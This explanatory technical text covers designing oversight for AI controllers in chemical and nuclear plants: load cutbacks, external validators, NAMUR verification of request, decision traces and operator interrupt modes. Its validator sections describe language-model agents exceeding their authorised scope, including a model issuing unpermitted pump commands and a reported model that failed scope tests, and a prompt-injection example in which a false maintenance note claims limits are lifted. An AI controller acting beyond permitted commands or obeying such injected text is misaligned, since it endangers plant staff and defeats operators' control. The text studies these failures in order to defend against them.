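Requiring both signals makes a false cutback less likely, but if either signal is missing, a needed cutback won't happen. KEPCO and KHNP can accept this because the reactor trips if the cutback fails. They class the cutback among the controls "not required for safety" and run those controls on different hardware and software from the protection system.

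Engineers tested the idea at full power on two Korean reactors, Yonggwang 3 and 4, while bringing them into service. In one test they disconnected the plant from its outside electrical load, and in the other they stopped a main feedwater pump. Seo, Sohn and Lee, in *Simulation of Reactor Power Cutback System Tests for YGN 3 and 4*, report that both units settled at reduced power without a trip. If the control systems, including the cutback, had not worked properly, low water level or high pressure would have tripped the reactor. These tests are stronger evidence than Schwanke's simulation, though the plants were new and the operators knew about the planned faults in advance. Hwang and Ahn found in a simulation that the method could also prevent a trip after a single control rod falls in by accident.

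Turbine runback also reduces load. Valves close to cut the turbine's steam supply, and the reactor follows by inserting its control rods at their normal speed. Quinn and colleagues describe what should happen when a pressurised water reactor loses its connection to the grid. The turbine begins to speed up, so its valves close. Steam pressure rises, the rods move in and surplus steam goes to the condenser or the open air. The plant should settle at 10 to 15% power, running its own pumps and lights.

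Turbine power and reactor power don't fall at the same rate. In one Westinghouse design, turbine power falls by about 10 percentage points a minute and reactor power by about 5. After four minutes at those rates from full power, the turbine would be at 60% and the reactor at 80%, and the plant would have to release the surplus steam. Therefore, only plants that can release enough steam or have a cutback system can lose their full load without a trip.

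| Reduction | Trigger | Rate | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANDU setback | Any of ten parameters | 6 points a minute in the cases Koclas describes | 60% |
| Power cutback | Large loss of electrical load, or too few feedwater pumps | One step | 60% after a loss of load, in the US design |
| Runback after loss of the grid | Generator disconnected | About 5 to 20 points a minute for the reactor, depending on design | 10 to 15% |

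All these reductions follow fixed logic to an end point that engineers chose in advance. An AI controller could decide when to start a reduction or how large to make it, but the designer can still specify the allowed rates and end points.

### How many trips a reduction might have avoided

Quinn and colleagues searched the reports of 383 reactor trips in the United States from January 2007 to July 2012. They selected 96 that a better system or process might have prevented. The 96 include maintenance errors and failures in the protection system, so reducing power would not have prevented all of them.

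Feedwater faults make up 56 of the 99 causes identified. Main feedwater pumps and the turbines that drive them account for 18, and these are the most obvious candidates for an automatic runback. If runbacks had prevented all 18 trips, the total of 383 would have fallen by about 5%. At the review's estimate of two days lost per trip, this would have saved about 36 days of output across the whole US fleet in five and a half years.

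The reviewers make a broader case for automating the response. In about 70 of the trips, the operators had at least a little warning, and in 41 they had taken manual control of a system that normally runs automatically. Following a written procedure takes time, and people under pressure can miss steps. But a fast response also depends on working equipment. If the air supply to a feedwater valve fails, the plant has no other way to move the valve in time, however quickly a controller diagnoses the fault.

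### Ship engines

A ship's engine is more likely than a factory's to be essential to safety when it develops a fault. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/411* (2020) sets rules for passenger ships on domestic voyages. If a ship's engine room is sometimes unattended, an automatic system must shut down the affected part of the machinery and sound an alarm when a serious malfunction presents an immediate danger. However, it may stop propulsion only in cases that could lead to "serious damage, complete breakdown, or explosion".

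Engine makers provide automatic shutdowns for faults such as overspeed, low lubricating-oil pressure and explosive oil mist in the crankcase. For less urgent faults, slowing the engine instead leaves the ship able to steer. The regulation doesn't specify how far or how fast the engine should slow, so the designer has to decide for each engine.

The crew may have a way to override an automatic shutdown, because losing the engine is sometimes better than losing the ship. The override must be hard to operate by accident, and a visible signal must show when it is active. The shutdown and slowdown controls should be separate from the alarm system.

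The regulation applies the same principle to electricity. If a ship normally runs on several generators and loses one, it must keep the others from overloading so that propulsion and steering continue. It can do this, for instance, by disconnecting less important equipment. The equivalent for a chemical plant would be a list of the services that must keep running when load is reduced.

### Two cooling faults in the invented plant

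In the partial cooling fault described earlier, heat removal drops to 1,500 kW and the wider limit of 40 points applies. The controller cuts the feed from 100% to 70% at 5 points a minute, half the highest rate it may use, and each minute of cutting removes another 100 kW of heat:

Surplus heat after *t* minutes = 500 − 100*t* kW

Time until the surplus is zero = 500 ÷ 100 = 5 minutes, at 75% feed

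Average surplus during that time = 250 kW

Peak temperature rise = 250 × 300 seconds ÷ 40,000 = about 1.9 K

After six minutes the feed is at 70%. The reaction produces 1,400 kW of heat and the cooling removes 1,500 kW, so the reactor cools by 0.15 K a minute. It returns to its normal temperature about 18 minutes after the fault, having used one-eighth of the margin to the trip. This ramp would be too slow if the reaction sped up as it warmed.

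Now suppose the cooling fails completely. At full feed the reactor would warm by 3 K a minute and trip after 5 minutes. With the same 5-point ramp:

Surplus heat after *t* minutes = 2,000 − 100*t* kW

Temperature rise after *t* minutes = 3*t* − 0.075*t*² K

Time until the rise reaches 15 K = about 5.9 minutes

The ramp gains less than a minute. Cutting the feed to 70% instantly would gain only a little more, because the remaining 1,400 kW of heat could not be removed. The trip would come after about 7 minutes. Only a shutdown works, and the operator can't be expected to order it in time, so the trip has to stop the reactor.

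A load reduction has to pass two checks. At the end point, the heat produced must be no more than the cooling can remove. With a limit of 40 points, the reaction still makes 1,200 kW at the lowest feed, so the controller can deal with a loss of up to 800 kW, or 40% of the cooling. The peak on the way down must also stay below the trip setting. For a steady ramp that continues until the heat balances:

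Peak temperature rise = 0.0015 × (initial surplus in kW)² ÷ (2 × heat removed per minute of ramp in kW)

The surplus is squared, so doubling the fault quadruples the peak. For a loss of 800 kW at 5 points a minute, the peak is 4.8 K, still well below the trip.

The controller can tell the two faults apart early, because after one minute of the ramp the reactor has warmed by about 0.7 K with partial cooling and by 2.9 K with none. If there is no cooling, the controller should warn the operator that a shutdown is coming and shouldn't describe the feed cut as a remedy.

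### When cutting load is the wrong response

Reducing load doesn't reduce every hazard. Flammable gas leaking from a vessel at full pressure keeps leaking when the feed drops to 70%. If the stirrer in a reactor stops, unreacted material can build up and later react all at once, and reducing the feed doesn't remove the material already there.

Cutting load can even increase the hazard. In a boiling water reactor, which makes steam directly in the core, suddenly closing the turbine valves raises the pressure and collapses steam bubbles. The denser water slows more neutrons, and the reactor's power rises sharply. Quinn and colleagues explain that American reactors of this type therefore trip when they lose their load above about a third of full power. A later version can lose its load at full power without tripping because it can send 110% of the normal steam flow around the turbine and quickly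 slow the pumps that circulate water through the core. An action that is safe on one machine may therefore be dangerous on another that looks similar, so an AI model shouldn't assume that permission to take an action on one applies to the other.

Equipment can also become unstable at part load. If the flow through a compressor falls too low, the gas repeatedly reverses direction, which is called surge and can damage the machine. On the Korean reactor, operators move the control rods by hand below a preset power, so reducing power below that level would give them extra work during an emergency. The designer should choose a reduced load at which the equipment is stable and the automatic controls still work, as CANDU's designers did with 60%.

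A successful cut can also hide a growing fault, which is a harder problem. Suppose dirt gradually blocks the invented plant's cooler, and heat removal falls by 10 kW every minute. If the controller does nothing, the reactor warms by 3 K in 20 minutes and sets off any alarm set at that level. But cutting the feed by half a percentage point a minute keeps heat and cooling balanced, so the temperature stays constant and the alarm doesn't sound. Under the ordinary limit of 10 points, the controller has to ask the operator after 20 minutes, which reveals the problem. Under the wider limit, it could cut the feed to 70% over an hour with the temperature still normal. The operator therefore needs an alarm on the size of the cut or on the cooling, as well as on temperature.

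Load reduction can also delay a shutdown that the plant needs. At Arkansas Nuclear One in December 2009, operators stopped one of Unit 2's two main feedwater pumps because a bearing was overheating, then began reducing power at the limited rate their procedure allowed. The remaining pump delivered less water than engineers had assumed in the training simulator, the level in one steam generator kept falling, and the operators had to trip the reactor. At Brunswick 1 in North Carolina in 2010, the automatic runback acted too late because parts fitted to the sensing lines in 1977 delayed its signal, and the reactor tripped on low water level.

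At Wolf Creek in Kansas in October 2010, operators were inserting control rods to reduce power to a level the backup water supply could support. The supervisor realised they would not finish in time and ordered a manual trip, but the reactor had tripped automatically one second earlier. A controller that cuts load needs a written threshold for abandoning the cut and calling for a shutdown. In the invented plant, that threshold could be a temperature 1 K above the predicted curve after the first minute, which would leave about four minutes before the trip if the cooling had failed completely.

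## Checking each action before it reaches the equipment

A limit on feed cuts protects the invented plant only if something other than the AI controller enforces it. The validator enforces the limit using a deterministic check or simulation outside the AI model, and accepts or rejects each proposed action. It sits between the controller and the conventional loops, and the controller should have no other way to change a setpoint.

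### Why the model can't enforce its own limits

A language model may not follow limits written into its prompt. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) gave each model the simple task of finding a route from a faulty plant state to normal operation, using a map of states and the permitted moves between them. If the route included a move that wasn't on the map, the model was prompted again and told to avoid the paths it had already tried, but most retries repeated one of them.

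Those models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Language models also make mistakes in physics. Vyas and Mercangöz had them control two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one heater. In one comparison, a model predicted a temperature of 309.5 K after 30 seconds, while the heat equations gave 306.2 K. Some of the models' calculations left out heat losses, and others covered the whole 30 seconds in a single step. A model that makes such errors is unreliable for checking whether its own proposal is safe. A conventional controller held the temperature more closely than any of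 the language models, which is a good reason to keep conventional controllers in the control loops.

Someone could also tamper with what the model reads. Vyas and colleagues warn in their tutorial of prompt injection, in which text hidden in the model's input acts as an instruction. A false maintenance note that the feed limit has been lifted might change what the controller proposes, but it can't change the limit stored in the validator. The validator should also read the plant's instruments directly. If it relied on the controller to report that two measurements confirm a cooling fault, a mistaken report would make it apply the wider limit on feed cuts.

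### From proposal to action

The tutorial sets out a sequence that works for most kinds of plant:

1. The controller writes its proposal in a fixed format that names the equipment, the new value and the rate of change.
2. The validator checks the proposal against the limits and the current state of the plant.
3. If the validator accepts the proposal, the change goes to the control loop. If not, the validator returns a reason.
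4. The controller tries again with the reason added to its prompt.
5. If the controller runs out of retries or time, a fallback that engineers designed in advance takes over.

In simplified form:

Proposal = model (plant state, fault, plant knowledge, earlier rejections)

Verdict = validator (plant state, proposal, plant rules or simulation)

The model's explanation of its proposal doesn't appear in the second line, so a persuasive argument for a bad action can't affect the verdict.

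In the invented plant, a partial cooling fault has cut heat removal to 1,500 kW, and the wider limits for a confirmed fault apply. The exchange might go like this:

| Attempt | Proposed feed cut | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points in one step | Reject | Largest single cut is 10 points |
| 2 | Two cuts of 10 points, at 10 points a minute | Reject | At 80% feed, heat still exceeds cooling by 100 kW |
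| 3 | Cuts of 10, 10 and 5 points, at 10 points a minute | Accept | Temperature peaks 0.9 K above normal, then holds |

Vyas and colleagues advise that a rejection message should include the limit, the equipment and how far the action would exceed the limit, because a model corrects itself much faster with this information than when it is told only that the action was rejected.

How many retries to allow depends on whether retrying helps. On Vyas and Mercangöz's largest maps, which had 25 states, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini found a valid route at the first attempt in 85% of cases and within five retries in all of them. A small open model, LLaMA 3.2, improved only from 25% to 30%. The tutorial recommends limiting how often the same kind of failure may recur rather than just counting attempts. If the controller has twice proposed a single cut larger than 10 points, a third try is unlikely to go better,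 but a new reason for rejection may be a sign of progress.

The retry budget also needs a time limit, because the plant keeps changing while the model works. Each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds on the real heaters, compared with an average of 12 seconds on a simulated copy. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the difference to the real heaters still responding to the previous command, so that the readings no longer matched the expected values. The invented reactor would warm by 0.9 K in 73 seconds, so the validator should read the plant's state again just before it releases an action.

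The fixed ramp from the previous section is a suitable fallback for the invented reactor. It lowers the feed to 70% at 5 percentage points a minute and needs no language model. If the ramp started after 73 seconds of failed attempts, the temperature would peak about 2.8 K above normal, far below the trip temperature.

The plant probably doesn't need a language model for this fault. The tutorial recommends conventional logic where the possible faults are few and well understood, and where the plant needs a response within milliseconds. A language model is more useful when engineers can't list every fault and response in advance, but the fallback is also hardest to design in those cases. If nobody has confirmed what the fault is, the fallback may have to hold the feed where it is and call an operator.

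### Rules and simulation

A rule-based check compares the proposed action with lists and limits. It can determine whether the named valve exists, whether the plant may move from its present state to the proposed one, and whether the size and rate of a change are within bounds. These checks take almost no time, so the controller can retry many times.

However, rules of this kind don't predict how the plant will respond. The second proposal in the table satisfies every limit on size, rate and total. After two minutes the feed is at 80% and the reactor is 0.9 K above normal. But the remaining 100 kW of surplus heat keeps warming the reactor by 0.15 K a minute, and it trips about an hour and a half later.

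A simulation can find problems that rule checks miss. The validator copies the plant's current state into a mathematical model, applies the proposed action and calculates what happens next. It accepts the action only if the plant reaches a safe state soon enough and stays there, without needing more from any valve or pump than it can deliver. Even a short simulation takes up most of the time in each attempt, so the controller has time for fewer retries. It therefore makes sense to apply the rules first and simulate only the proposals that pass.

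The validator's result is only as accurate as its model of the plant. Suppose the model assumes that the damaged cooling system still removes 1,600 kW of heat, when it removes only 1,500. Heat and cooling then appear to balance at 80% feed, so the validator accepts the second proposal. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Detection to Action* that a simulation can test an action only against faults that someone has already modelled. To allow for errors in the model, they suggest checking each proposal against a range of possible conditions. If the validator also had to test the cut to 80% with 100 kW less cooling than it estimated, it would reject it. Such a margin sometimes reduces production more than necessary.

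The validator can still check actions against its rules when nobody has modelled the fault, but passing the check is weak evidence that an action will help. This is another reason to keep the ordinary limits on the size and duration of actions during an unforeseen emergency.

### Watching the plant after the action starts

Runtime monitoring compares the plant's actual response with the one the simulation predicted. With the wrong cooling figure, the validator expects the reactor to settle 0.6 K above normal. Instead, it is 0.9 K above normal after two minutes and still warming:

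Gap after two minutes = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 K

Growth of the gap = 0.15 K a minute

Time until the gap reaches 1 K = 2 + (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.15 = about 7 minutes

The threshold suggested in the previous section for abandoning a feed cut is a gap of 1 K. When the reactor crosses it, the temperature is 1.6 K above normal and the trip is almost an hour and a half away, so an operator has plenty of time to choose between a deeper cut and a shutdown.

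Every action upsets the plant a little, so the monitoring software has to ignore some disturbance. In the system that Vyas and colleagues built, the software does not treat expected deviations after an approved action as a new fault unless they cross a hard safety limit. This prevents repeated false alarms, but a second fault could go unnoticed if it looks like the effect of the first correction. Comparing the measurements with a predicted curve reduces that risk, because the software then ignores only deviations that match the prediction.

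Monitoring can't replace checking each action beforehand. If an action is hard to reverse, such as adding a chemical to a reactor, a warning two minutes later may be useless.

### NAMUR's scheme for requests from outside

An AI controller often runs outside the plant's control system, on a separate server or in the cloud. NAMUR, the automation users' association, first published an arrangement that lets outside software read plant data but not change anything. A further recommendation, NE 178 (dated 10 March 2025), adds a controlled way to send changes back, called verification of request. NE 178 covers requests from any outside software, not only AI.

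In *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) implemented the scheme's six steps on one industrial computer connected to a laboratory plant. They sent it one valid request, which set a stirrer to 700 revolutions a minute, and seven that should fail. The system handled all eight as intended.

| Step | What it does | What failed in the test |
|---|---|---|
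| Authentication and authorisation | Checks who is asking and what they may change | An unknown user, and an operator without permission for that setting |
| Request verification | Checks that the request is complete | A request without a description |
| Mapping | Finds the plant values that the request would change | A type of change that nobody had defined |
| Propagation | Holds the request in a queue | An attempt to fetch a request from an empty queue |
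| Acceptance | Checks that the equipment is ready | A change that needed a key person to be present, who wasn't |
| Mapping verification | Calculates the new values and checks their range | A value outside the permitted range |

The plant's owner writes the rules for these steps. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) gives an example in which outside software sends a request to close the valve that fills a water tank. The system accepts the request only if the water level is above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum.

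If a request changes several values, the system must make all the changes or none, because one value may make sense only together with another. For example, in a plant that mixes two ingredients in a fixed ratio, raising one flow after rejecting the change to the other would spoil the product.

The last two steps use current plant data, which helps when the plant changes while the controller is computing an action. A request can still become outdated in the queue. Suppose the controller requests a 10% cut in feed, but the operator cuts it from 100% to 90% by hand before the system processes the request. The system calculates the change from the current value, so the feed falls to 81%. Each request in the laboratory system has a creation timestamp, which a designer could use to discard requests that are too old. An absolute target, such as 90% feed, would also avoid the double cut.

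For security, NE 178 withholds information that a language model needs for a useful retry. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the requester learns the status of its request but nothing about the plant's internal systems. When Zhao and colleagues requested a value outside the permitted range, they received only a message that mapping verification had failed. A language model would have to guess which value was wrong and by how much. A reasonable compromise is to tell the controller the limits on the few setpoints it may change, without revealing anything else about the plant.

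The laboratory test shows that each check can stop the kind of error it is meant for. It can't show how often the system would pass a bad request from an AI controller, because it included only one or two examples per check and people sent the requests by hand. Zhao and colleagues say that industry has not yet fully implemented NE 178, and that most existing implementations are proprietary products from companies such as ABB and Emerson. The scheme's range checks are also rule-based, so a plant that needs simulation has to add it.

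### Google's cooling controller in 2018

Google used two separate layers of checks well before NE 178. In 2016 the company and its AI laboratory DeepMind had built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, so the developers let a new version make the changes itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it worked:

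1. Every five minutes, the system in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and checked the best of the rest against safety constraints that the operators had written.
4. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen actions again, against its own constraints, before carrying them out.

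If the AI violated a safety constraint anyway, the system automatically and gradually returned to a neutral state to avoid a sudden change in cooling. The site's conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could return to them at any time.

The confidence filter was the weakest of these protections because it was part of the AI. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong output, particularly in conditions its training data didn't cover. The local check didn't depend on the model's confidence or on the cloud software working correctly.

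Gamble and Gao acknowledged that the checks reduced energy savings. They had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it later. Even so, they reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency over the period before AI control grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how often either check rejected an action.

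The system was designed to save energy in normal running and would be too slow for most emergencies. It takes readings every five minutes, so if the invented reactor's cooling failed just after one, the temperature would rise by 3.75 K before the controller could detect the failure. AI has since taken direct control of other equipment, including the distillation column in Yokkaichi and the gas plant at Fadhili described earlier.

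### Language-model agents on two simulated plants

The most detailed test of a language model with a validator in fault recovery comes from Vyas and colleagues, who published it in June 2026. They divided the work among six software agents, only some of which use a language model:

- The monitoring agent detects the fault with conventional statistics or machine learning.
- The planning agent, a language model, chooses the operating state that the plant should move to.
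- The action agent, also a language model, chooses the commands or setpoints that will get it there.
- The simulation agent tries them on a model of the plant.
- The validation agent accepts or rejects the result with fixed checks.
- The reprompting agent sends the reason for a rejection back to the agent that made the mistake, using prepared text where possible.

Before choosing, the two language-model agents receive an extract from a database of the plant's equipment, permitted states and limits.

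One of the simulated plants is a mixing unit that fills three tanks, then empties them one by one into a fourth. Most of its faults make the main pump's route unusable, so the agents have to switch to a bypass pump. If a sensor is faulty, the main route still works and they should keep using it. The other plant is a stirred reactor much like the invented one, with conventional control loops for temperature, level and feed. The agents choose new setpoints for these loops.

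The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models that were already old by 2026. They ran each model ten times on every fault. A run on the reactor counted as a success only if the validator approved one of the model's proposals within five retries. If the fixed fallback had to take over, the run counted as a failure, even if the reactor kept working.

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini, successes in 10 | GPT-4o-mini, successes in 10 |
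|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit | Blockage | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

The mixing-unit results add up to 50 out of 50 for GPT-4.1-mini and 41 out of 50 for GPT-4o-mini, but the published totals are 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60. The published totals probably include ten fault-free runs that the researchers did earlier with each model. Adding ten successes to each result gives exactly the published numbers, though the researchers don't say they did this. Without those runs, GPT-4o-mini's success rate falls from 85% to 82%.

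The paper's discussion also reports that GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every scenario, but the model failed twice on the fouled reactor. Overall, it succeeded 28 times out of 30 on the reactor, compared with 23 for GPT-4o-mini.

#### Extra commands

GPT-4.1-mini issued all 780 activations that the mixing unit required, and GPT-4o-mini issued all 895, but GPT-4o-mini also added others. When the main pump was weak, its action agent correctly started the equipment for the bypass route but often started the main pump as well, even though the planning agent had already chosen a route that avoided it. Of GPT-4o-mini's 184 activations for that fault, 71 were not permitted.

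A check that only confirms that every required command is present would have passed all of these proposals. The validator therefore has to compare the whole proposal with a list of permitted commands and reject anything extra. Vyas and colleagues similarly suggest restricting the action agent from the start to the equipment on the chosen route.

GPT-4o-mini's planning agent made a different mistake in response to the sensor fault. It planned an unnecessary switch to the bypass, and the action agent carried out that plan without error. A list of permitted commands for the bypass route would not catch this mistake, because every command was correct for that route. The validator must also check whether the chosen route suits the fault.

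#### When retries helped

The benefit of retries varied widely by model and fault. With the weakened pump in the mixing unit, four of the nine GPT-4o-mini runs that needed correction succeeded after retries. With the stuck cooling valve in the reactor, none of six did. GPT-4.1-mini typically needed retries for the same valve fault, about two on average, but succeeded every time. Allowing no retries would have lost most of those successes, while allowing more would probably not have helped GPT-4o-mini. Designers have to test their chosen model on the faults it will handle to find out how many retries are useful.

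When dirt built up on the reactor's cooling surface, the temperature rose above the normal safety threshold even with the cooling valve fully open. The agents then lowered the feed, as the AI controller does in the invented plant. They were right to reduce load, but it would have been better to do so before the temperature crossed the threshold.

#### Speed and weight of the evidence

A single call to a language model took two or three seconds. A whole run took much longer, because the software also had to fetch plant data, simulate the result and sometimes start again:

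| Average time | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run, mixing unit | 32.7 seconds | 40.7 seconds |
| Whole run, reactor | 51.9 seconds | 43.3 seconds |

The invented reactor would warm by about 0.65 K in 52 seconds, which is acceptable with 20 minutes available.

Ten runs per fault are too few to establish that a controller is reliable. A controller that fails 1 time in 10 would still succeed in all ten runs about 35% of the time. The results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes these models make than of how often they make them.

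The experiment also left out two difficulties of a real plant. The researchers assumed that the monitoring software had already identified the fault, and they chose small models partly because the task did not include diagnosis, which they expect to need stronger reasoning. Their method also relies on an accurate simulation of the plant. In the version of the reactor that the tutorial provides for other researchers, the same program serves as both the plant and the validator's simulation, so the prediction has no modelling error. Newer models would probably do better on the mixing unit, but they would not make a poor simulation more accurate.

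### The decision trace

The system should record every proposal in a decision trace, so that people can later review the controller's behaviour. Vyas and colleagues consider this trace non-negotiable for industrial use. Theirs contains the proposed action, the plant information the model received, the validator's verdict and the outcome. It also includes the exact version of the model, because a cloud provider may change a model without notice. In NAMUR's scheme, as Pakala and Diedrich describe it, the system stores each request and reply with the time at every step.

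For the second attempt in the invented plant, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 20 seconds after the cooling fault |
| Model | Name and exact version |
| Plant state | Confirmed cooling fault, feed 100%, reactor 0.25 K above normal |
| Information supplied | Limits for this state, estimated cooling of 1,500 kW, reason for the first rejection |
| Proposal | Two feed cuts of 10 points, at 10 points a minute |
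| Rule check | Passed |
| Simulation | Failed, with 100 kW of surplus heat at 80% feed |
| Action on the plant | None |
| Next step | Third attempt |

The trace must include rejected proposals as well as the actions that reached the plant. If a validator blocked every unnecessary start of the main pump, the plant's ordinary records would show nothing wrong, even though the controller kept making the same mistake. The operators would discover how much they depended on the validator only when it failed to block one of these starts.

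## Choosing when and how the system interrupts the operator

The validator can block a bad proposal, but only a person can permit a feed cut beyond the written limits or tell the AI controller that a fitter is about to restart the cooling pump. The controller therefore sometimes has to interrupt the operator. The designer has to write down which events trigger an escalation and choose an interrupt mode for each one. The mode sets what the controller does while it waits and what happens if nobody replies.

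### What should trigger an escalation

CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators become aware of it. Its guidance suggests adding points for human intervention based on safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in plant state. For the invented plant, the triggers could be:

| Trigger | Example | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
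| Nearness to a limit | Trip less than 30 minutes away at the current rate of warming | Controller makes the cuts it is allowed |
| Rejected proposals | Two rejections for the same reason in a confirmed cooling fault | Fixed ramp to 70% feed starts |
| Low confidence | Temperature 1 K above the predicted curve | Controller holds the feed |
| Conflicting sensors | Temperature rises, but cooling-water flow reads normal | Ordinary limits stay in force |
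| Used-up action budget | The fault needs more than the 10 points allowed in an hour | Controller asks for the rest at the start |
| Lost communication | No valid message from the controller for 30 seconds | Conventional loops hold the last setpoints |

Time remaining is a better measure of how close a process is to a limit than distance in degrees. A reactor that is 5 K above normal and steady is in no immediate danger, while one that is 2 K above normal and warming by 3 K a minute will trip in about four minutes. Power grid software often uses the simpler measure, distance from the limit. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes an "activation threshold" that keeps a learned controller idle until a line's load reaches a set share of its thermal limit.

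For low confidence, the trigger should compare the plant with the prediction rather than rely on the model's own confidence score.

When the retries run out, Vyas and Mercangöz's system passes control to "a conservative fallback policy or a human operator". In a plant, the fallback policy should start even when the system calls the operator, because the operator may need several minutes to respond.

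A controller that has lost its connection can't report the loss, so the validator or the control system has to detect the missing messages. If only the link to the operator's screen fails, the controller still works but nobody sees its questions, so it should treat every question as unanswered from the start. CISA also tells owners to set thresholds for returning to control without AI, for example when the AI system's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety.

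Even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false escalations if real faults are rare. Suppose a trigger runs once a minute and fires wrongly 1 time in 1,000. That makes about ten false escalations a week. If a real fault occurs once a year, the operator gets about 525 false escalations for each real one, and will probably stop taking them seriously. Requiring three consecutive readings removes most errors caused by momentary noise, but it delays escalation by two minutes and doesn't help with a sensor that drifts.

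### The four interrupt modes

A trigger determines that a person must hear about a problem. The mode determines how much depends on the answer.

| Mode | What the system does meanwhile | What silence means | When the mode is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report after acting | It has already made the change | The change stands | The change is hard to reverse or its effect is hard to measure |
| Act unless vetoed | Waits for a fixed time, then acts | Permission | The operator may not have seen the message |
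| Wait for approval | Takes only the steps it is already allowed to take | Refusal | The plant gets worse during the wait |
| Hand over control | Holds the plant until the operator accepts control | Nobody has taken over, so the plant goes to its fallback state | The operator has too little time to take over |

The fallback state is the condition the plant enters when the controller stops acting or nobody answers. If nobody accepts a handover during a confirmed cooling fault, the hypothetical reactor goes to 70% feed. If nobody answers a request for approval, the feed stays where it is, because the system treats silence as refusal.

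When the controller may act unless the operator vetoes the action, silence counts as permission. This mode is therefore suitable only for actions within the pre-authorised limits. Otherwise, the controller could exceed any limit by sending a request while the operator was away. Actions in the "ask first" class need explicit approval.

The screen should have separate buttons for "seen" and "approved". Without a "seen" button, the controller can't distinguish an operator who has read the message and wants another two minutes to think from one who is out of the room. If nobody presses "seen" within two minutes, the system can call the shift supervisor while there is still time for a decision.

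The modes correspond to levels on the ten-level automation scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. In the scale's widely used later wording, waiting for approval is level 5, where the computer carries out a suggestion if the person approves. Acting unless vetoed is level 6, where the person has a limited time to veto the action. Reporting after acting is level 7, where the computer acts first and then informs the person. Handing over control is level 1, where the person does everything, or levels 2 to 4 if the controller keeps offering suggestions.

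The scale ranks the modes by how much the computer does alone, and that ranking doesn't always match how safe they are. Level 5 gives the operator more authority than level 7, but its safety depends on what happens if the operator doesn't answer a request. The reactor stays safe if the request was to raise the feed, but heads for a trip if it was to cut the feed during a cooling fault. The designer therefore has to choose a mode separately for each action.

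### Fitting an answer into the time available

In the partial cooling fault, the invented reactor warms by 0.75 K a minute and trips after 20 minutes. Cutting the feed by 30 points, at 5 points a minute, solves the problem. But the reactor keeps warming during the first part of the cut and gains another 1.9 K, so the cut has to start before the temperature is that close to the trip:

Warming allowed before the cut = 15 − 1.9 = 13.1 K

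Latest start = 13.1 ÷ 0.75 = about 17.5 minutes after the fault

Cutting takes five minutes to stop the warming, but the reactor warms more and more slowly during that time, so cutting can start as late as 17.5 minutes into the 20, rather than at 15. That leaves no reserve. To keep the peak 1 K below the trip, cutting must start by about 16 minutes.

Everything that happens before the cut has to fit into this time. Suppose the steps take as long as this:

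| Step | Minutes | Minutes since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two measurements confirm the fault | 1 | 1 |
| The controller prepares a proposal and the validator checks it | 1 | 2 |
| The operator notices the message | 3 | 5 |
| The operator understands the situation | 6 | 11 |
| The operator decides and answers | 3 | 14 |

The operator answers with 3.5 minutes to spare, and the temperature peaks about 12.4 K above normal. But if the operator must first spend five minutes on another problem, the answer comes after 19 minutes, too late to prevent a reactor trip. The designer should therefore plan for the time a slow or busy operator needs rather than the average. The alarm guidance, which allows 20 to 30 minutes for a response, would rule out relying on the operator for this fault.

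If the reaction doubles in speed with every 10 K, an operator has almost no time to act. The cut would have to start within about one minute, even if the controller cut all 40 of its points at the highest permitted rate of 10 points a minute. The language-model agents described earlier took most of a minute to respond, so conventional logic should start the cut, and the language model should work out what to do next.

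Nuclear engineers have written rules for how soon a safety analysis may count on an operator to act. Under the common 30-minute rule, automatic systems must handle the first half hour of an accident without help from the control room. The 1994 edition of the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 instead added a minimum time for diagnosis to minimum times for carrying out the actions. The American Nuclear Society has since revised the standard, so a designer should work from the edition in force. Operators can still act sooner, but the analysis may not rely on it. A chemical plant can make the same distinction by letting the operator change or stop the feed cut at any time, without relying on the operator to start it.

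### Choosing a mode and a default

The four modes lead to very different results in the same partial cooling fault:

| Mode | Cut starts after | Peak above normal | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report after acting | 2 minutes | 3.4 K | Same result |
| Act unless vetoed, with 5 minutes to object | 7 minutes | 7.1 K | Same result |
| Wait for approval | 14 minutes | 12.4 K | Trip after 20 minutes |
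| Hand over control | Later than 14 minutes | More than 12.4 K | Fallback cut to 70% starts at 16 minutes, with a peak of 13.9 K |

Reporting after acting is the best choice here because a late cut risks a shutdown, while an unnecessary cut to 70% loses some production and the operator can reverse it. A veto period would let an operator who knows about the fitter prevent an unnecessary cut, but it would use up a quarter of the margin to the trip and would be far too long if the reaction sped up.

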